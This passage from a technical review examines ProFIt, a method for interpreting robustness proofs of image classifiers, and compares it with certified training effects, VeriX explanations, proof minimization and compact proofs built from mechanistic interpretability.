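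The missing parts of the object are also ambiguous. The CROWN-IBP network on MNIST needs about three times as many features per proof as the standard one, so its top map shows a smaller part of the proof. The strokes missing from that map could appear in the maps of the other features. Banerjee and colleagues show maps for complete sets of four and five features, but they do not report whether the other maps contain the parts missing from the top one.

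They also judge the maps by eye. They chose images they considered representative of their classes and give no score for how much of each map falls on the object. They didn't ask people unaware of the training method to rate the maps. Scaling the values for display can make faint responses look stronger or weaker, so a response that seems to have disappeared may only be faint. The main comparison uses one network per training method on each data set, so some of the differences could be peculiar to those networks.

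The verifier guarantees that the neuron stays within its interval for every image in the region, but the gradient map that illustrates this feature gives only a rate of change, and nothing guarantees that a slightly different image would produce a similar map. Singh and colleagues criticize popular explanation methods for lacking such guarantees, warning that this can create a false sense of confidence, and ProFIt's maps are adapted from methods of this kind. Banerjee and colleagues do not test how much the maps change between similar images, or between networks trained the same way from different random starting weights.

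### Whether certified networks have many inactive neurons

The CROWN-IBP maps could be sparse because much of the network is inactive, rather than because it has learned to focus on the object.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that training on interval bounds favours inactive neurons, which output zero for every image in the region. An inactive neuron has the interval [0, 0], so it adds no uncertainty to later layers, and switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the final bound. Shi and colleagues warn that too many inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity to classify. Their remedies include a penalty for unbalanced activity and normalisation at every layer, which earlier work had included only in part or not at all. The CROWN-IBP networks in the ProFIt experiments come from the method's original 2020 release, before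 these remedies. Mao and colleagues found that networks with certified training have sparser activations even when such remedies are used.

If all the neurons connecting a pixel to the top feature are off, the pixel has no effect on the feature, and both kinds of map are blank there. The sampled maps from 2023 therefore resolve the objection about always-on neurons but not this problem with inactive ones.

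Inactive neurons would also explain why the search found small sets on the CROWN-IBP networks even with a random ranking. If most penultimate neurons have the interval [0, 0], there are few others to include, whatever the order. But the sets could also be small because many different small sets are sufficient. Counting the neurons with the interval [0, 0] on each network would help distinguish these explanations. ProFIt already computes those intervals, but the published tables do not include the count.

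Interval training also penalizes the weights of neurons that stay on. If a first-layer neuron gives a pixel the weight w, the pixel adds 2ε|w| to the width of the neuron's range before the ReLU, whether it belongs to the object or the background. Training therefore tends to shrink weights that do not help enough to offset the extra width. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this effect mathematically in networks without nonlinear functions. It derives the conditions on the weights that make interval bounds exact and shows that these conditions severely restrict the network, which helps explain why robust networks lose accuracy. Experiments in the paper indicate that the results carry over to ReLU networks.

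The loss of accuracy can be large. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ProFIt experiments were trained with ε = 8/255. At that setting, CROWN-IBP reached 48.25% accuracy in the *CTBENCH* experiments of Mao and colleagues, compared with 78.71% for PGD and 91.27% for standard training. A network that misclassifies about half of its test images may well have stopped using some informative parts of the object. On MNIST, the loss is under one percentage point at ε = 0.1, so the missing strokes can't have mattered much for classification.

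None of this contradicts the description of the maps, and Banerjee and colleagues themselves link selectivity to regularisation. The disagreement is over whether certified training removes background in particular. If it does, the object's share of the total response should rise. If training instead weakened the response to all pixels equally, the object and background would both fade from the map and that share would stay the same. The share would be easy to measure on MNIST, where the digit is roughly the set of pixels that aren't black, and measuring it would quantify a comparison that has so far been made by eye.

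## Using an interpreted proof to judge a network

In the introduction to their monograph, Singh and colleagues argue that even if a verifier proves a network safe, its behaviour "cannot be considered trustworthy" if the proof relies on "meaningless features not aligned with human intuition". In their chapter on ProFIt, they make the weaker claim that such behaviour cannot be considered "fully trustworthy". Banerjee and colleagues suggest that developers could choose between similarly robust networks by looking at what their proofs rely on.

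### What a strange map could reveal

A strange map does not weaken the certified claim. If the verifier is sound and free of bugs, every image in the region gets the correct class, whether the proof relies on the strokes of a digit or on a corner of the background. The trust argument therefore has to be about images outside the region, of which there are a great many because the property only covers small changes to one test image. Singh and colleagues note that a global property, not tied to a particular test image, would give a stronger guarantee. But global properties are hard to formulate for images because a single pixel has no clear meaning.

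Suppose a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them. If ε is 2/255, a background pixel with brightness 120 out of 255 can only vary between 118 and 122, so the grass still looks like grass in every image the property covers. A valid proof can therefore rely on the grass, even though the network may fail on a cow standing on a beach. A developer could see this risk from a map concentrated on the grass, but not from the certificate.

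This is a prediction about accuracy, and Banerjee and colleagues do not test it. One could test it by taking many networks with similar accuracy and certified robustness, measuring how much of each network's maps falls on the object, and then measuring how much accuracy each network loses when the objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. If the trust argument is right, networks whose maps fall more on the object should lose less accuracy. To justify running a verifier, the maps should also predict these losses better than ordinary saliency maps, which don't require one.

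A developer who already has images with new backgrounds can measure the network's accuracy on them directly. The maps would be most useful when nobody knows which conditions will change.

### Choosing between two networks

In the development process that Singh and colleagues describe, an expert writes the properties a network should satisfy and a verifier checks how many of them hold. Developers repair the network until enough do, and after release they watch for inputs that no longer resemble the training data. ProFIt would be useful after verification, when two candidates have done about equally well. A careful comparison might go as follows:

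1. Verify both networks on the same test images and keep the images for which both proofs succeed.
2. Run ProFIt on each proof and check the sign of each extracted neuron's net weight, which priority ignores.
3. Draw maps for all the extracted features and measure how much of the response falls on the object.
4. Prefer the network whose proofs rely more on the object, provided the difference holds across many images.

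The sign check and the measurement are additions to the published method.

In the published MNIST results with ε at 0.02, α-CROWN proved the property for almost the same number of images on the COLT and CROWN-IBP networks. COLT's maps preserve more of the digit, which counts in its favour. But with ε at 0.1, α-CROWN proved the property for 192 fewer images on the COLT network. If real inputs can vary by that much, a developer who picked COLT for its maps would have fewer certified images, though some of the uncertified ones may be robust and merely hard to prove.

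On CIFAR-10, the maps would have helped a developer choose a network. With ε at 0.2/255, α-CROWN proved the property for slightly more images on the standard network than on the COLT and CROWN-IBP networks. The maps favour the robustly trained networks, which are the better choice at 2/255, an ε too large for the standard network. But a developer could also have learned this by verifying at the larger ε. Comparing maps makes sense only after comparing robustness at every ε that matters in practice.

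The maps can also mislead on their own. A developer might choose a network whose map has a clean background only because many neurons are inactive, and lose accuracy as a result. Or they might reject the SABR network for MNIST because its map looks odd, although nobody has linked that oddness to any failure.

### Explanations made of pixels

Verifiers can also produce explanations directly. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through an image one pixel at a time. It checks whether the network's answer would stay the same if that pixel and all those already found irrelevant could vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves this, the pixel is irrelevant too; otherwise it goes into the explanation. Unlike ProFIt's maps, the finished explanation comes with a guarantee that the answer will stay the same as long as the pixels in the explanation stay fixed and the others vary by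 no more than ε.

Durand (2025) points out a drawback of these explanations in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*. If a network withstands every change to an image within ε, all the pixels are irrelevant and none are left to explain the answer. But ProFIt has a proof to interpret only for these images. At any given ε, the two methods are therefore useful on different images. A developer who wanted to use both on the same image would have to run VeriX with a larger ε.

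Durand measured the problem on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255. An explanation counted as non-trivial if the verifier found at least one irrelevant pixel and an attack could still change the answer. On a standard network, 299 of 300 images had non-trivial explanations, compared with only 120 on a network with adversarial training at 4/255.

Durand's remedy is to train the network to withstand changes only to the pixels that influence it least. With 5% of the pixels varying during training, 294 of 300 images passed, and the network kept an accuracy of 88.87%. The verifier proved an average of 140 of the 1,024 pixels irrelevant, compared with 20 on the standard network, but the average explanation still contains 884 pixels.

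Hadad and colleagues applied the same kind of guarantee to circuits inside the network. They compared circuits tested on sampled inputs with circuits that a verifier had checked over the whole input region. All the verified circuits stayed faithful throughout the region, but far fewer of the others did. The verified circuits took longer to find but were about the same size.

### Shorter proofs of the same statement

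Verifiers are complex programs, and a bug or a rounding error can make one report a proof that doesn't exist. Some verifiers therefore write out their proofs for a separate program to check. These proofs can be enormous, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to shorten them.

Their verifier assumes that a counterexample exists, splits the problem into cases, and derives a contradiction in each. It stores many lemmas as it works, each tightening the range of a value in the network. The method traces each contradiction back to the lemmas used to derive it and deletes the rest. It then looks for remaining lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. In the paper's small example, the bounds imply that a quantity known to be zero is at most −2, which is a contradiction. Without one of the lemmas, the upper bound rises to −1,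 which is still a contradiction, so the method can delete that lemma too.

Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. For a set of drone collision-avoidance networks, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 steps to 53,000. That is still too long for a person to read, and Isac and colleagues don't intend the proofs to be read. But the shorter proof still establishes the original statement about the original network, whereas ProFIt's sufficient set concerns a pruned network.

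Deleting lemmas is also easier to do well than pruning neurons. Removing a lemma can loosen a bound but never tighten it, so deleting the lemmas with the smallest contributions first leaves the fewest possible for each contradiction. Pruning a neuron can either loosen or tighten ProFIt's bound, so its search can keep unnecessary features.

This idea might also work in ProFIt, though Banerjee and colleagues do not try it. ProFIt could replace a neuron's interval with a looser one that is still valid, such as the one from plain interval arithmetic, instead of pruning the neuron. If the lower bound stayed at zero or above, the result would still be a proof about the original network. The important neurons would be those whose tighter intervals are needed for the proof. However, if plain intervals were already enough to prove the property, as they may be after certified training, this version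 would single out no neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

ProFIt starts with a proof and looks for an explanation, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By studying the weights, they found that the networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

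| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main parts | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs prove weaker bounds because the explanation is incomplete, and wherever it doesn't account for what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds even among proofs of the same length, so the bound can serve as a score for the explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this score to compare rival accounts of networks that had learned a kind of abstract multiplication. The paper's own account allowed shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact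 proofs as a way to assess explanations of a network's mechanism, however they were produced.

ProFIt has no such score, so if someone misreads a map, no bound gets worse and nothing else reveals the mistake. But a developer could use a verifier to test some readings. If a map suggests that a neuron doesn't depend on the background, the developer could let the background pixels vary much more than the others and recompute the neuron's interval. If the interval barely widens, the reading is right, at least over that range. If it widens a lot, either the reading is wrong or the verifier's bounds are too loose to tell.

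Compact proofs have so far worked only on very small networks. Gross and colleagues found that when a proof assumes the worst about how small unexplained errors in different parts of a network combine, the errors compound and can make the bound worthless. They also say their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

### Speed and scale

ProFIt itself is fast. On the largest network that Banerjee and colleagues timed, which has seven layers and 10 million parameters, it took an average of 6.28 seconds per property on an ordinary processor and 0.30 seconds on a graphics processor.

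Inspecting the maps by eye takes much longer than extracting the features. For the COLT and CROWN-IBP networks on MNIST at ε = 0.02, the average set sizes imply about 4,600 maps. At the reported speeds, an ordinary processor would extract all the features in about six minutes, while a person who spent five seconds on each map would need more than six hours. This is another reason to measure the object's share of each map automatically.

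The verifier is the main limit on scale. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues listed vision transformers and ImageNet classifiers, which sort full-size photographs into a thousand classes, as out of reach. ProFIt also can't use probabilistic verifiers such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

According to Singh and colleagues, verifiers could handle networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers by 2025, but they could not necessarily prove much about every such network. When Durand ran CROWN on a standard seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with ε at only 0.25/255, it proved robustness for 33 of 300 images. On the smaller standard network in the ProFIt experiments, α-CROWN proved robustness for more than half of the images at a similar ε. The comparison is rough because the verifiers differ, but ProFIt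 would have had few proofs to interpret on Durand's network.

Robust training lets verifiers handle larger problems. Durand also used CROWN on networks for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. After certified training, the verifier could prove an average of 782 of the 4,096 pixels irrelevant for changes of up to 4/255. Verifiers that write out checkable proofs handle smaller networks. The largest in Isac and colleagues' experiments had seven layers of 250 neurons.

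### Singh's later work

The abstract of Singh's June 2026 keynote describes methods for certifying that language models write secure code and the risk of catastrophic conversations. Other methods make a model's output satisfy formal rules during generation, or build agents that provably obey constraints on privacy and misalignment. Singh argues that such certificates generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

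This work suggests that the worry about trust could also be addressed by certifying behaviour under a wider range of conditions instead of examining what a narrow proof relies on. Someone still has to think of those conditions and write them down, whereas a map might reveal a dependence that nobody had thought to rule out. The keynote abstract does not mention interpreting proofs. The 2025 monograph presents ProFIt much as it was in 2024, without extending it to earlier layers or probabilistic verifiers.
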